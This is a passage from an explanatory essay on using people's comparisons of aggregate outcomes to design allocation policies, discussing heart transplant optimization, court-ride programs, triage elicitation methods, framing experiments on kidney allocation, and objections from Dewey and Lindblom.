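The researchers trained their policy on the respondents' average utility and scored it with the same utility. This is a fair test of the optimization because the months used for scoring weren't used in training. The current rule's low score is less informative, since its designers had other aims and didn't have the respondents' weights.

The study also didn't test whether people like the policy, because the ten test questions used hypothetical outcomes. The researchers could have shown respondents the columns for the current rule, the greedy rule and the optimized policy, without labels, and asked which they preferred.

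The study also doesn't compare different ways of asking people for their preferences. Zilberstein and colleagues write that their results justify asking about long-run goals rather than about individual decisions or scoring rules. But neither the main text nor the appendices report a group that chose between patients or weighted attributes, so we can't tell whether those formats would have led to a policy with a competitive ratio of 0.50 or 0.94. The greedy rule scored 0.92, so a policy can do well on these preferences even if its designer never asked about them.

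The comparison with the current rule is also weakened because the simulator uses the same predictions of life-years to choose recipients and to score the results. Suppose two patients would each gain nine years, but the model predicts 7 for one and 11 for the other. The greedy rule picks the second patient, and the simulator counts a gain of 11 years. The current rule doesn't use these predictions, so it benefits less from such errors. The optimized policy does use them, so its advantage over the current rule is probably overstated, though the study doesn't allow an estimate of how much. The researchers also fitted the prediction models to records from 1987 to 2022, which include the months they used for testing.

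In *Near-Optimal Dynamic Matching via Coarsening with Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026), the same team warns that registry data reflect past inequities in access to care, and that factors missing from the records may affect patients' outcomes. A policy that follows the predictions could worsen those inequities. The earlier simulation in that paper also assumed that every offer led to a transplant, and the description of the newer simulator doesn't mention refusals.

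### When hospitals respond to the rule

A simulation based on past records assumes that doctors and hospitals would have treated, listed and removed the same patients under any rule. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, by the same research group, gives many reasons to doubt this.

In 2018, the US adopted its current system of six urgency levels. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart, went into the second-highest level, while those with a longer-lasting implanted pump went into the fourth. The share of patients whom doctors supported with a balloon pump until a transplant rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. Balloon pumps can cause bleeding and other complications, so some patients may have taken on medical risk to move up the list. These figures don't measure how many doctors had good clinical reasons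 for using balloon pumps, and many doctors have since switched to a newer type of pump.

The optimized policy doesn't use these levels, but it could create a similar incentive. A patient predicted to live 12 years with a new heart and three without it has a predicted gain of nine years. If a device leads the model to predict only one year without a transplant, the gain rises to 11, even if the patient is no sicker than before. The simulator can't show how often this would happen, because its records come from doctors who were responding to the 2019 rule.

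Hospitals can also change measured survival by deciding who stays on the list. Between 2010 and 2024, about 20 percent of heart candidates left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death, and hospitals had judged more than a third of them too sick for the operation. Removing a dying patient can keep the death out of a hospital's performance record. Suppose 1,000 candidates go without a transplant and 130 of them die within a year, so survival is 87 percent. If hospitals remove 30 of those patients before they die, and the measure leaves them out, survival rises to 89.7 percent. That increase is nine times the largest difference between policies in the simulations, even though no patient lives longer. A system that states its goals as outcomes therefore still has to prevent people from raising the figures without helping patients.

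Transplant centers accept fewer than 1 percent of the offers they receive, and how regulators judge them may influence their decisions. Acceptances rise slightly in May, just after a reporting period closes in April, which may be because centers put off riskier operations until a failure would have less effect on their next rating. Organ recovery organizations also respond to oversight. After federal officials began scrutinizing organs given to patients out of order, the share of such allocations fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 9 percent by early 2026.

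The paper suggests relying less on facts that doctors can change, such as device use, and auditing a random sample of cases. It also presents the opposing view that some apparent manipulation is good medicine. A doctor who sees that a patient is in more danger than their official level indicates may use a device to correct the rule's mistake, and a policy that prevents this could lead to deaths.

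People can also respond strategically to the survey. The paper predicts that small rural centers will favor sharing hearts over longer distances, which would benefit them, and that urban centers will favor shorter distances. It makes this point about attribute weighting, but outcome-level questions also include a row for travel, and people can shift the average by exaggerating. Suppose 25 people give travel an average weight of 0.04, and a surgeon at an urban center truly gives it 0.30. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 0.05. If the surgeon answers as though only travel matters, the average rises to about 0.08, and the final policy keeps more hearts close to the donor.

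## How have outcome comparisons been used outside transplantation?

Public defenders in the United States represent people who can't afford a lawyer, and some of their clients miss court because they have no way to get there. A judge may then issue a warrant, which can lead to an arrest and weeks or months in jail. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) studies a hypothetical program that would give some of these clients free rides. Like the heart study, it covers both people's preferences about overall results and the search for a policy, but it trades off only two results, one of which is arguably not a result.

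### Why equal spending can mean fewer people in court

The simplest way to get as many people to court as possible is to rank clients by how much a ride would help per dollar:

(chance of appearing with a ride − chance without one) / cost of the ride

The program then offers rides from the top of the list until the money runs out. This favors people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheaper. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated the effect from records of 65,193 court dates in Santa Clara County, California, where Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than White clients. With a budget of $50,000 a year, the program would spend $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile in each direction and that everyone who gets one appears in court.

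A common remedy in research on fair algorithms is to require equal spending per person across groups. Suppose a ride raises a client's chance of appearing from 75 to 100 percent, so four rides produce one extra appearance on average. A round trip costs $20 for a client two miles away and $50 for a client five miles away. With $1,000, the program can buy 50 short trips, for 12.5 extra appearances, or 20 long ones, for 5. Moving $1,000 from a group that lives nearby to one that lives farther away therefore results in 7.5 fewer appearances.

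In practice, distances vary within each group. The first dollars moved to the farther group reduce total appearances only slightly, because they pay for the shortest trips that group still needs. Each further shift reduces total appearances by more than the last.

### What the survey asked

To measure how people feel about this trade-off, the researchers invented a jurisdiction with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients, in which Black clients live farther from court on average. They calculated the largest possible number of extra court appearances for every way of dividing a $50,000 budget between the groups. The resulting curve is a *Pareto frontier*, a set of options in which improving one result means worsening another.

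They then recruited 297 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents read about the program and chose one of five points on the curve, including one with the most appearances and another with equal spending.

The vast majority gave up some efficiency so that the program would spend more on Black clients. Among both Democrats and Republicans, the average choice was close to equal spending, but opinions within each party varied widely. Either always maximizing appearances or always requiring equal spending would therefore disappoint many people.

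Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe the efficiency respondents gave up as the number of people who avoid jail because they got a ride. Not everyone who misses court goes to jail, so keeping one person out of jail is worth more than one extra court appearance. Someone willing to give up ten appearances to make spending more equal might not accept ten more people in jail.

### Writing down the trade-off

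The utility function in their simulations is, in simplified form,

U = share of clients who appear − λ × (sum of the groups' spending gaps)

A group's spending gap is the absolute difference, in dollars, between average spending on its members and average spending on everyone. Each dollar of that gap is weighted by λ (lambda), which the article gives as 0.0006 in its text and 0.004 in a table of results. An invented example with two groups of equal size shows how much this discrepancy matters.

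| Spending per person in each group | Appearances per 1,000 clients | U if λ = 0.0006 | U if λ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 and $4 | 800 | 0.7988 | 0.7920 |
| $5 and $5 | 795 | 0.7950 | 0.7950 |

With the smaller λ, the policy with unequal spending is better. With the larger one, equal spending is worth the loss of five appearances.

The researchers chose λ themselves rather than estimating it from the survey. They suggest that designers could show people the expected results of several policies, then adjust the formula until it matches their choices. But the shape of the formula limits what designers can learn from these choices. In the example, anyone whose λ is above 0.0025 prefers equal spending, so that choice doesn't distinguish a λ of 0.003 from one of 0.03. Adding options with smaller gaps wouldn't fully solve this, because everyone who values a dollar of equality more than the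 appearances gained by giving it up will still choose exact equality.

The penalty for a spending gap is also the same whichever group gets more. Someone who wants to spend more on Black clients than on White ones, perhaps to make up for other disadvantages, needs a different formula. The general version of the utility allows this because its first term can give different clients different values. In one of the researchers' examples, an appearance counts for more if the client often encounters the police, since an open warrant is then more likely to lead to jail. The example also gives a ride some value even if the client doesn't show up.

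### Is equal spending a goal?

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call their approach consequentialist, and a 2021 draft of *Learning to Be Fair* contrasts it with approaches that focus on the process of making decisions. But their utility function combines an outcome, getting people to court, with equal spending, which describes how the program distributes its money rather than what happens to its clients.

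Equal spending also doesn't produce equal benefits. In the earlier example, $1,000 buys one group 50 rides and the other 20. Someone who wants both groups to get the same number of rides would have to spend more on the group that lives farther away. For someone who thinks every community is owed an equal share of public money, equal spending is itself a goal. Both people might choose the equal-spending option in a survey whose options differ in appearances and spending.

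The method could work with either view, because designers can replace the spending gap with a gap in rides or in appearances. But they have to know which gap people care about, and they can't learn that from a survey that shows only spending.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that if the budget covered rides for everyone, equalizing spending might not make sense. Such a program would spend more on people who live farther away, but nobody would go without a ride. This suggests that equal spending matters mainly when money is short, as a stand-in for fair access.

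### From the formula to a policy

Finding the best policy for this utility function is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem in which the goal and all the limits are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. The unknowns here are the chances that each type of client gets each kind of help. The spending gaps don't fit at first, because ignoring a sign is not a linear operation. The researchers solve this by adding an unknown *w* for each gap and requiring

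−*w* ≤ gap ≤ *w*

If the gap is −$1.30, *w* must be at least 1.30. Because *w* lowers the score, the computer sets it to the minimum, 1.30. With 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five kinds of help, the computer finds the best policy in one or two seconds.

A new program won't know how much rides help, so it has to learn while it operates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use a *contextual bandit*, a method that balances trying out decisions against making the ones that already look best:

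1. The program gives the first few clients randomly chosen help.
2. For each new client, it uses the results so far to estimate how each kind of help affects different people's chances of appearing.
3. It puts these estimates into the linear program and finds the best policy.
4. It follows that policy for the client, records whether they appear, and returns to step 2.

Always relying on the current estimates would be risky. If the first few clients from a distant neighborhood happened to miss court despite getting rides, the program might never offer rides there again. One version of the method, *upper confidence bound*, assumes that each option's effect is near the top of its plausible range. If a ride might raise attendance by anywhere from 5 to 30 points, it uses a value near 30, so the program offers some rides and collects data on their effect. Another version, *Thompson sampling*, draws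 a plausible value at random. A third, *ε-greedy*, uses the best estimates but occasionally makes a random choice.

The researchers tested these versions in 2,000 simulations, each with 1,000 White and Vietnamese clients and a budget of $5,000. Clients could get a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. The first two versions lost less utility during the learning period than assigning help at random, and at every stage they had also produced better policies for future clients. Random assignment eventually led to a nearly ideal policy, but many clients got unsuitable help in the meantime. Stopping it early meant fewer clients got unsuitable help, but the resulting policies were worse.

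The next table shows how far the program's spending per Vietnamese client fell below the $5 target for all clients, with and without a penalty for unequal spending.

| Method | With the penalty (λ = 0.004) | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | $2.21 less | $3.36 less |
| Thompson sampling | $1.21 less | $2.19 less |
| ε-greedy | $1.29 less | $2.38 less |

The penalty narrowed the gap by about a dollar, but more than half of it remained. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe this λ as a mild preference for equality. The average survey respondent wanted nearly equal spending, which would probably have required a larger λ, although the survey described a different population.

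Adding the penalty doesn't require the program to collect more data, at least in the researchers' mathematical guarantees. They prove that poor estimates reduce utility by at most twice the average of the worst error for each type of client. If every estimated chance of appearing is within one percentage point of the true value, the chosen policy's utility is within 0.02 of the best possible. The penalty doesn't affect this limit because the program knows what rides cost and can calculate spending exactly. This is a practical advantage of a goal that describes decisions, since a penalty for unequal appearances would depend on estimates and the same proof wouldn't cover it.

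### What people see when they choose from a menu

The rides survey offered five policies. Other researchers have offered more and given people more help exploring them.

In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) used outcome comparisons for software that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. Such software makes two kinds of error, flagging people who wouldn't reoffend and missing people who would. Users moved a slider to trade one error against the other. They could also pick a point on a curve showing the tradeoff between total errors and the difference in errors between Black and White defendants, or between men and women. The screen then showed how many people the chosen model would classify correctly and incorrectly, either as colored dots or in sentences.

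In the data for race, reducing the difference between groups from 158 people to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three more errors for each person the gap shrank by. These numbers are for predictions, and what happens to defendants also depends on whether judges follow those predictions.

In an experiment with 286 people recruited online, those who used the screen with sentences answered 66 percent of questions about the trade-offs correctly, compared with 56 percent for those who saw dots and 37 percent for those who had neither screen. The last group rated its understanding about as highly as the others did, so people may not notice when they have misunderstood a trade-off.

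When asked to choose between fewer total errors and more equality, 22 percent of users picked the model with the smallest difference between groups, and 17 percent picked the one with the fewest errors. Averaging their positions on the curve would give both sets of users a model they had rejected. Yu and colleagues suggest voting rules or negotiation instead. Seeing the trade-offs also changed how much nearly half of the users trusted the software. Some trusted it less, including one participant who did so after realizing that researchers could adjust it to get almost any result.

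The researchers interviewed six experts on criminal justice, all of whom identified the trade-offs correctly, but despite the study's title, they didn't test the screens with designers. *Orbit* (2024) describes a later tool for designing systems that rank items by several objectives. While thinking aloud, participants who used it mentioned trade-offs 28 times in total, compared with 15 times in a control group.

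### Asking just enough to recommend a policy

A menu of 25 policies with a dozen results each is too much to take in at once. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for recommending a policy after people compare policies two at a time. Its main example is housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and fewer than 23,000 housing units had become available in a year. The candidate policies differ in efficiency, fairness and ease of interpretation, although ease of interpretation is again a property of the rule and not a result.

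As in the cutting-plane method, each answer narrows the range of possible weights, with some allowance for inconsistent answers. The program then recommends the policy whose lowest score under the remaining weights is highest. Suppose there are two results, and the answers so far put the weight on the first between 0.4 and 0.7.

| Policy | Results | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
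|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The method recommends B because B is guaranteed to score 0.60. It also chooses questions to raise this guaranteed score as much as possible, rather than just to measure the weights.

Earlier results for the method came from simulations, so Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested it with 193 online workers in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They asked the workers to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020 and to help decide which COVID-19 patients should get a critical-care bed. The researchers generated 25 rules that scored patients by age and days of waiting, and used British data to simulate each rule's outcomes.

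Respondents saw the results of two rules side by side. For each rule, the screen showed total life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the survival rate and chance of getting a bed in each of six age groups, for a total of 14 numbers per rule and 28 per question. Showing survival and access separately lets people express a concern for either. The rides survey didn't allow this because it showed only spending. The program also used two measures of inequality between age groups, which respondents didn't see because the researchers thought they would be hard to interpret.

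Each respondent answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random, then compared the two policies recommended from those sets of answers. Of the 155 people who preferred one, 94 chose the policy based on the method's questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. Choosing questions carefully therefore helped overall, but the experiment couldn't show whether either policy was a respondent's favorite among the 25.

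The survey took 6.5 minutes on average, or less than 20 seconds per question, even before subtracting the time for instructions and three unrelated puzzles. Few people can weigh 28 numbers in that time. Respondents probably looked at a handful, and a linear formula may have given weight to results they hadn't considered. About half said they worked in healthcare, but the group was mostly young and White and included more men than women.

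Of the 193 people, 128 gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave, but a real hospital would need one policy for everyone. Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos, in *Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage*, proposed a system that questions several stakeholders and then recommends a compromise.

### A choice for today or weights for later

If people can see the whole menu of policies, their choice is valid for any kind of preference, including ones with thresholds or diminishing returns, and designers don't have to express those preferences as a formula. Johnston and colleagues also point out that every policy on their menu could be implemented, at least according to the simulation.

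The difficulty comes when the menu changes. Suppose a county can choose from three ride policies, and later the price of rides falls.

| Spending gap between groups | Appearances per 1,000 clients today | Appearances after the price falls |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 820 | 850 |
| $2 | 810 | 846 |
| $0 | 780 | 840 |

Someone who picks the middle policy today accepts a loss of 10 appearances to narrow the gap from $4 to $2, but refuses to lose 30 more to close it. If each dollar of the gap matters equally to them, narrowing it by a dollar is worth between 5 and 15 appearances. After the price falls, closing the rest of the gap means losing only 3 appearances per dollar, so they should now choose equal spending. Designers who had recorded only a preference for the middle policy would wrongly expect them to choose it again.

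If closing the gap later meant giving up 10 appearances per dollar, designers couldn't rely on today's choice and would have to ask again. One expert interviewed by Yu and colleagues described stakeholders who say that wrongly flagging someone is three times worse than missing someone who reoffends. Designers can apply a ratio like this to a new set of models, but a slider position has no clear meaning once the curve behind it changes.

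Johnston and colleagues' method falls between the two approaches. It assumes a linear utility function, but 16 results still leave 15 free weights. Ten answers can't determine all the weights precisely, though they may be enough to choose well among 25 policies. By comparison, the heart study needed about 40 questions per person for five free weights.

Designers can also reuse a utility function to evaluate options outside the original program. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that discouraging judges from issuing warrants might reduce jail time more simply and effectively than providing rides. If designers know how much people value avoiding jail relative to attending court, they can compare that reform with a ride program. Knowing only which of five ways to distribute rides people prefer wouldn't help them make this comparison.

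Some methods learn a utility function without assuming that it is linear. The Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) summarizes a talk by Peter Frazier, of Cornell University and Uber, about choosing COVID-19 testing policies at Cornell. He recommended learning stakeholders' utility functions with *Bayesian optimization*, which searches for the best input to a function whose formula is unknown. The method predicts the function's value for every option, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and uses both to decide what to ask or try next.

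The same approach could suit product experiments. A company testing versions of an app might measure sales, complaints and loading time for each, and ask a manager to compare the results. From the answers, the company would gradually learn, for example, that slower loading hardly matters until it exceeds two seconds. Learning thresholds like this usually requires more answers. The company could then score versions it tests later without asking the manager to judge every pair.

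### Letting recipients shape the objective

In the designs described so far, respondents mostly judge a system from outside. When recipients take part in allocation, designers typically ask what each of them wants and then maximize total satisfaction, without asking whether that is the right goal. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) proposes asking participants both how much they value the items and how much they care about objectives such as limiting inequality.

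Their main example uses a model from behavioral economics by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With two people, each person's overall value is

own benefit − α × (how far behind they are) − β × (how far ahead they are)

Here α measures how much someone minds having less than the other person, and β how much they mind having more. Suppose a community garden is to be divided between Amir, who would get 10 units of benefit from the whole garden, and Beth, who would get 6. The standard approach gives all of it to Amir, for a total benefit of 10. If both have an α of 0.4 and a β of 0.3, their dislike of this result lowers Amir's overall value to 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 and Beth's to 0 − 0.4 × 10 = −4, for a total of 3.

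Giving Amir 37.5 percent of the garden and Beth the rest provides each with 3.75 units of benefit. With no inequality to subtract, the overall value is 7.5, the highest possible. Shirali and colleagues call the drop in ordinary benefit, from 10 to 7.5, the *loss*, and the rise in overall value, from 3 to 7.5, the *gain*. With a milder dislike of inequality, such as an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.05, the best division would still give everything to Amir.

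They prove that the loss, relative to total benefit, grows at most in proportion to how strongly people dislike inequality and doesn't depend on how many people take part. In some cases, the gain is any number of times larger than the loss. But the gain can never be negative, because the new allocation is by definition the one that scores highest on the participants' stated values. A positive gain therefore doesn't show that designers have understood those values correctly. The results are theoretical, and applying them would require a reliable way to measure how much each person minds inequality.

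One participant can also lose a lot even when the total loss is small. Amir's benefit falls from 10 to 3.75, and Shirali and colleagues show that the worst individual loss can grow in proportion to the number of participants.

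## What do comparisons of outcomes distort or leave out?

People who compare outcomes don't need to predict what a decision will lead to. But they have to judge totals covering thousands of strangers, which can introduce different errors. Totals also leave out some things people care about.

### One patient or many

In *Discrepancy between Medical Decisions for Individual Patients and for Groups* (1990), Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky gave some physicians and students medical cases about one patient and gave others the same cases about a group of comparable patients. Those who read about one patient often made different decisions from those who read about a group. Redelmeier and Tversky concluded that physicians think more about personal concerns when they picture one patient and more about general effectiveness when they picture many. In one scenario, a treatment for a blood condition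 would help on average but could do harm. Students recommended it more often for one woman than for many.

If this held generally, respondents would set different priorities when asked about one candidate than when asked about yearly totals, even with the same facts. But later researchers had trouble finding the effect. A team that repeated the blood-condition scenario with enough participants to detect a difference found none. Hux, Levinton and Naylor (1994) found that physicians were about as willing to prescribe a drug to one patient as to recommend it in a practice guideline.

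In a further experiment, 69 resident physicians and medical students and 99 undergraduates ranked nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine, either for one patient or for 1,000. Each vaccine prevented some cases of flu but occasionally caused a reaction twice as bad as the flu. No vaccine received an average rank of about 8.4 for one patient and 8.2 for 1,000, where 10 is worst, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of patients explained about 4 percent of the variation in people's answers in Redelmeier and Tversky's blood-condition scenario, but less than half a percent in the repeat of that scenario and in the vaccine experiment.

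People do often change their minds about a bet when they can make it many times. The economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a bet with even chances of winning $200 or losing $100 but would have accepted 100 of them. Over 100 bets, the wins almost certainly outweigh the losses, and the same person gets both. With patients, the gains and losses go to different people. If five patients each gain ten years and five others each lose two, the total is a gain of 40 years, but the second five get none of it. The researchers who ran the vaccine experiment suggested that people are reluctant to add up gains and losses across patients, and so treat 1,000 patients as they would treat one.

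An outcome profile combines recipients' gains into a single figure before respondents see it. Suppose one policy gives each of ten heart recipients ten more years of life, and another gives five of them 18 years and the other five only 2. Both average ten years per recipient, so the life-years row is the same for both policies. A respondent who objects to the second policy cannot say so unless the designers add another row, such as the share of recipients who gain less than five years.

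### Six kidneys and twelve patients

There is stronger evidence that people respond to how patients are grouped. Colby, DeWitt and Chapman (2015), in *Grouping Promotes Equality*, asked 470 people recruited online to distribute six kidneys among 12 patients. The six patients on the left of the screen had a high chance of a successful transplant, and the six on the right had a low chance. Some participants typed in how many kidneys each side should get, while others chose patient by patient. The chance of success appeared either once above each side or under every patient's photo. The table shows how many participants gave all six kidneys to the patients with a high chance of success.

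| | Chance shown for each side | Chance shown for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants divided kidneys between sides | 40% | 55% |
| Participants chose individual patients | 52% | 75% |

Thinking about groups therefore made people less likely to aim for the most successful transplants. The allocation of kidneys changed less than these percentages did. In the 40 percent condition, the stronger side still got 4.8 of the six kidneys on average, compared with 5.5 in the 75 percent condition.

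In two further experiments, everyone chose patient by patient, and the researchers changed only whether the 12 patients looked like one group or two. In the second experiment, with 246 people, the patients were either all at "Mountainview-Sunnyvale Hospital" or divided between a Mountainview and a Sunnyvale hospital, with all the stronger patients at one of them. In the third, with 1,000 people, the researchers labeled the two groups as having a high or low chance of success, which participants could already see under each photo.

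| Gave all six kidneys to the stronger patients | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital names, with photos, first names and ages | 39% | 31% |
| Hospital names, with patients identified only by number | 87% | 73% |
| Chance-of-success labels, stronger patients on the right | 85% | 71% |
| Chance-of-success labels, stronger patients on the left | 76% | 68% |

Adding a dividing line and two titles lowered the figure by 8 to 14 points. The effect also appeared in another experiment that grouped patients by month of birth.

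When participants in the third experiment explained their choices, 20 percent of those who saw two groups mentioned traits such as age, gender or looks, compared with 13 percent of those who saw one. Colby and colleagues think these explanations were mostly rationalizations, because people in the second experiment still spread the kidneys around when there were two groups, even though they saw no photos or names. This is good evidence that the traits weren't necessary for the effect, but the real motive is uncertain because few participants in either condition mentioned fairness.

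In the second experiment, photos, names and ages changed people's choices far more than grouping did. This is also a reason to worry about decision-level questions, which can prompt reactions to faces that outcome profiles don't show. Ages may have given some participants a principled reason not to go by the chance of success, but one participant in the third experiment wrote, "I considered their race, sex and appearance."

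### A mistake or a second value?

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman held that a rational person's preference between two options should not reverse when only the description changes. By this standard, someone who gives all six kidneys to the stronger patients when there is one group, but only four when there are two, has made a mistake in one of the two answers, but the standard doesn't settle which.

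With birth months, the answer seems clear, because hardly anyone would argue that people born in the spring deserve a share of the kidneys. The labels for high and low chances are harder to judge. Someone may believe that patients with poor odds deserve some hope, and may not notice in a mixed list of 12 that they are excluding all of those patients. In that case, the two-group screen made people aware of a value they already had.

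Equality does attract support when people judge whole allocations directly. *Allocating health care resources* asked students, just over half of them in law and the rest in economics and business fields, to choose among complete allocations in 16 situations. In 11 of these, the most popular allocation gave everyone equal health gains. Equal gains were generally more popular than maximizing total health. The students' answers also depended on the patients' circumstances. For example, they found dividing resources equally more attractive when patients started out in more similar health. This is some evidence that they weren't just splitting things evenly out of habit.

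Gretchen Chapman, one of the three researchers behind the kidney experiments, warns in the Association for Psychological Science's *Medical Resources Allocated Equally Across Groups, but More Efficiently Across Individuals* that the intuitions people use when debating a policy may differ from the ones they feel most strongly when deciding about a patient. Researchers could address this by showing each person both versions and asking them to reconcile their answers. Participants in the kidney experiments saw only one version, so they could not say which answer they would keep after considering both.

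The same problem could affect outcome profiles, because showing transplant rates by group also sorts patients into groups. If people tend to spread benefits across whatever groups they see, they will be more concerned about age when the rows show age groups and about geography when they show regions. Colby and colleagues didn't test tables of results, so this is only an inference from their experiments.

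### When it matters how recipients are chosen

People can judge two policies very differently even when the results are the same. Suppose a ventilator would help patient B more than patient A. A hospital could give it to B from the start, or give it to A and take it away when B arrives. In *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, participants rejected first come, first served for new patients and preferred to do the most good or help the worst-off. But they were split on whether to take a resource away from a patient who already had it. They clearly agreed on waiting until that patient had recovered or died. Comparing survival totals leaves this view out, but designers can add a rule against withdrawing treatment and have the computer find the best policy that follows it.

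Some concerns about procedure can be added to the profile as a row. Ashlagi and Roth explain in *Out of Sequence Offers* that offers take time and organs deteriorate, so efficiency sometimes means trying to reach a patient who will accept an organ while it is still usable. If a hospital gets an organ out of sequence for this reason, a profile listing only transplants and wasted organs shows an improvement, but the patients who were next in line may feel cheated. Designers could count how often a policy passes people over and let respondents decide how much waste they would tolerate to keep that number low.

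Priority for past living donors is more awkward to express as an outcome. If its purpose is to encourage donation, the profile should list the number of future donors, which someone has to forecast. If its purpose is to repay a debt, the obvious row is the transplant rate for past donors. But if only five of them need a heart in a given year, one more transplant raises their rate by 20 percentage points. If that row has a weight of 0.10 and a scale 60 points wide, like the other group rates in the heart study, utility rises by 0.033. One more transplant for any other candidate adds only about 0.00004 through the overall transplant rate. A past donor would therefore count more than 800 times as much as another candidate, which few respondents could have intended. A fixed rule, such as putting past donors first among equally urgent candidates, is easier to understand and control.

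Lotteries are also better written as an explicit rule than inferred from comparisons of outcomes. Some people think patients with equal claims should have equal chances, but if the totals are the same, an outcome profile looks identical whether patients were chosen by lottery or by alphabetical order. A computer maximizing expected utility also never needs a lottery. If giving the heart to A leads to a utility of 0.442 and giving it to B leads to 0.440, a coin flip has an expected utility of 0.441, so the computer will choose A. Designers could instead require a draw between two candidates whenever their predicted gains are within half a year of each other. According to the model's predictions, each draw would lose at most a quarter of a life-year on average. Predictions of how long a transplanted heart will last are so unreliable that a patient who loses by a few predicted months can reasonably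 call the two claims equal.

Many people would also forbid a policy from using certain traits, such as race or income. Reporting results by race doesn't enforce such a ban, since a policy could equalize transplant rates by giving extra points to one race, which may be what they object to. Similarly, someone might want more transplants for people from poor communities and still object to moving a patient up the list because of their address. Leaving a trait out of the policy's inputs prevents its direct use, but other facts about a patient can stand in for it. Equal treatment also depends on the whole rule, as Flanigan and Si point out, so someone still has to check how the finished policy behaves. Designers could run the optimization with and without the ban and show people both sets of results, so they can see which outcomes the ban makes worse.

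Patients who don't get a heart may think they are owed a reason. The current US rule has 68 priority tiers for adults. A doctor can explain that a patient at the second urgency level, within 500 nautical miles and with the preferred blood match, is in tier 3, while a patient at the fourth level, within 250 nautical miles and with the same kind of match, is in tier 11. The policy of Zilberstein and colleagues instead uses a neural network with 11 inputs and, judging by the layer sizes they report, about 12,000 fitted numbers. Designers could limit the search to rules that people can follow, such as a points formula, and measure how much utility this sacrifices.

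But a rule that is easy to understand may still rest on reasons that patients don't accept. A patient might understand that choosing another recipient improves the yearly totals and still think this has nothing to do with their own claim. That complaint is hard to quantify or to prevent with a constraint, because people disagree about which reasons are acceptable. Hospitals can let patients appeal, and committees can ask patients which explanations they would accept, but an optimizer can't replace either process.

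### Can people know their goals before they know the means?

Separating ends from means assumes that people can decide what they want before anyone works out how to get it. The philosopher John Dewey rejected this assumption in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He argued that people begin to value things when something is wrong with their situation. They form an *end-in-view*, an idea of a result that would fix the problem. They can't tell whether that result is worth pursuing until they know what achieving it would require, and what they learn often changes what they want.

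Dewey illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners discover they like the taste, and people start burning down houses whenever they want pork. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if the value of an end didn't depend on the means. He also denied that any end is final, since every result has further effects and can serve as a means to something else.

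An outcome profile partly answers this objection because its other rows show some of what people would lose for a better result in one row. The villagers would soon have changed their minds if they had compared profiles with a row for houses lost. Someone who gives up pork for this reason may value pork and houses as much as before, and have only learned that the pork isn't worth the houses lost.

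Dewey's objection is more serious when learning about the means changes the weights themselves, or when an important cost isn't listed. For example, a respondent might favor longer lives after a transplant, then learn that a policy achieves this by passing over patients who are close to death, and decide that no gain in life-years justifies doing so. Designers could test for such changes by asking the same outcome questions before and after explaining how the policy works. They could also let people revise their weights after seeing what the optimizer does with them.

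The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a related argument about government officials in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He thought officials facing complex problems could not follow the standard advice, which was to clarify and rank their values and then look for the policy that best served them. People disagree about values, and even a single official can't say in general how much of one goal to give up for another, because the answer depends on how much of each there already is.

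Lindblom thought officials should compare concrete policies instead. Suppose policies X and Y do equally well on five goals, but X does slightly better on a sixth and Y on a seventh. An official choosing between them only has to decide whether X's advantage on the sixth goal is worth its disadvantage on the seventh. People can also agree on a policy for different reasons. In one of his examples, liberals supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen welfare programs, while conservatives supported it to reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

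Lindblom's method is therefore close to some outcome-level formats. The workers who compared simulated triage rules for Johnston and colleagues were choosing between specific mixes of results, as were the lung committee members who studied curves of deaths against distance. He would have objected more to the hypothetical profiles in the heart study, which are used to set general weights before anyone chooses a policy.

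His doubts about general weights are easy to test. Designers could ask the heart study's sample question, then ask it again later with both survival rates raised by 25 percentage points. If preferences are linear, the increase shouldn't change people's answers. If many people do change their answers, their weights depend on the starting point, and designers should ask about results close to those they expect.

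Lindblom's approach could also keep officials from finding better policies. He wanted them to concentrate on policies that differ only slightly from the current one, because they understand those best. In the heart simulations, the optimized policy more than doubled the predicted life-years gained per heart, and it works nothing like the current list of tiers. Officials who adjusted that list a little at a time might never find such a policy, especially if some of the steps toward it made the results worse. Comparing outcomes lets people judge an unfamiliar policy without first understanding how it works, provided the predictions are sound.

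### Choosing the rows

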